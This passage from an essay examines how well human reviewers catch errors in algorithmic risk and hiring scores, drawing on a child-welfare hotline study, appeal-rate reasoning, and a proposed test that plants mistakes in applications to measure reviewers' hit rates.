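- Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.
- They investigated cases that should have been mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

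The first result shows that workers had only a modest ability to recognise wrong flags. They overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken flags and 34 per cent of all flags, which gives a d′ of about 0.24. The true d′ is somewhat higher, because "all flags" includes the mistaken ones. Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low, and showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high except in the highest-risk group.

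In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the algorithm would have produced with correct inputs, but even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. The researchers therefore also looked at what happened after an investigation. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families investigated, compared with 15 per cent of other families in the same range. This suggests that the workers had good reasons for investigating, although nobody knows what they would have found if they had investigated the reports they dismissed.

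The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still consult the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An explanation listing the inputs might have helped them notice the fault. It might also have persuaded them to trust the summary and stop looking at the records, which would have made them more likely to miss high-risk cases. The study can't show which would have happened, because the researchers examined past decisions and could not vary what the workers saw.

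In A's case too, an incorrect input made the score too low. The results suggest that a manager who has the CV and has experience judging applicants without a tool might well notice the error. But the hotline workers considered each of these reports, whereas many hiring managers never open the files of applicants whom the tool rejects. Recruiters who have always worked with such tools may also lack the hotline workers' experience.

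Green mentions this study as an exception to the evidence he reviews. The kind of mistake may explain the difference. The hotline workers could compare a faulty score with correct records, while judges who overrule a risk score are often predicting someone's behaviour themselves. Human review, like explanation, is therefore better suited to correcting A's wrong mark than a wrong prediction about B.

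### Accountability, appeal rates and testing the reviewers

Reviewers might look more carefully if they had to answer for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of automated aircraft cockpits in which social accountability reduced people's tendency to follow automated systems uncritically. This finding may not carry over to hiring, because pilots can often check a warning against other instruments, while a hiring manager has no similar way to check how a candidate would perform. Accountability could also make managers more reluctant to object to a recommendation if they expect criticism for a bad hire they chose themselves but not for one the algorithm recommended.

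The experiments with recruiters described earlier had no appeal stage, so they provide no figures on how often rejected applicants ask for a review or how often they succeed. A success rate would also be hard to interpret on its own. For example, if a rule wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 20 of them appeal and 10 succeed, the success rate is 50 per cent, but the procedure has corrected only 1 per cent of the mistakes. A low success rate could mean that the rule is accurate or that reviewers approve whatever it recommends.

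Green proposes making institutions justify their use of algorithms in advance. A government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. Private employers have no equivalent process, although a works council could serve part of the same purpose.

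An employer can still collect the evidence that Green asks for. It could take 100 old applications, introduce known mistakes into 20 of them, such as omitted part-time jobs, and give all 100 to the managers who will review the tool's recommendations. The share of planted mistakes that managers find is their hit rate. The share of unaltered files they object to is a rough false-alarm rate, since some of those files may contain real mistakes. If only half of the managers saw explanations, the exercise would also show whether the explanations helped them find errors. It would not show whether managers can recognise a wrong prediction based on correct information, because whether a prediction is wrong depends on how the applicant later performs in the job, which the employer cannot plant in a file.
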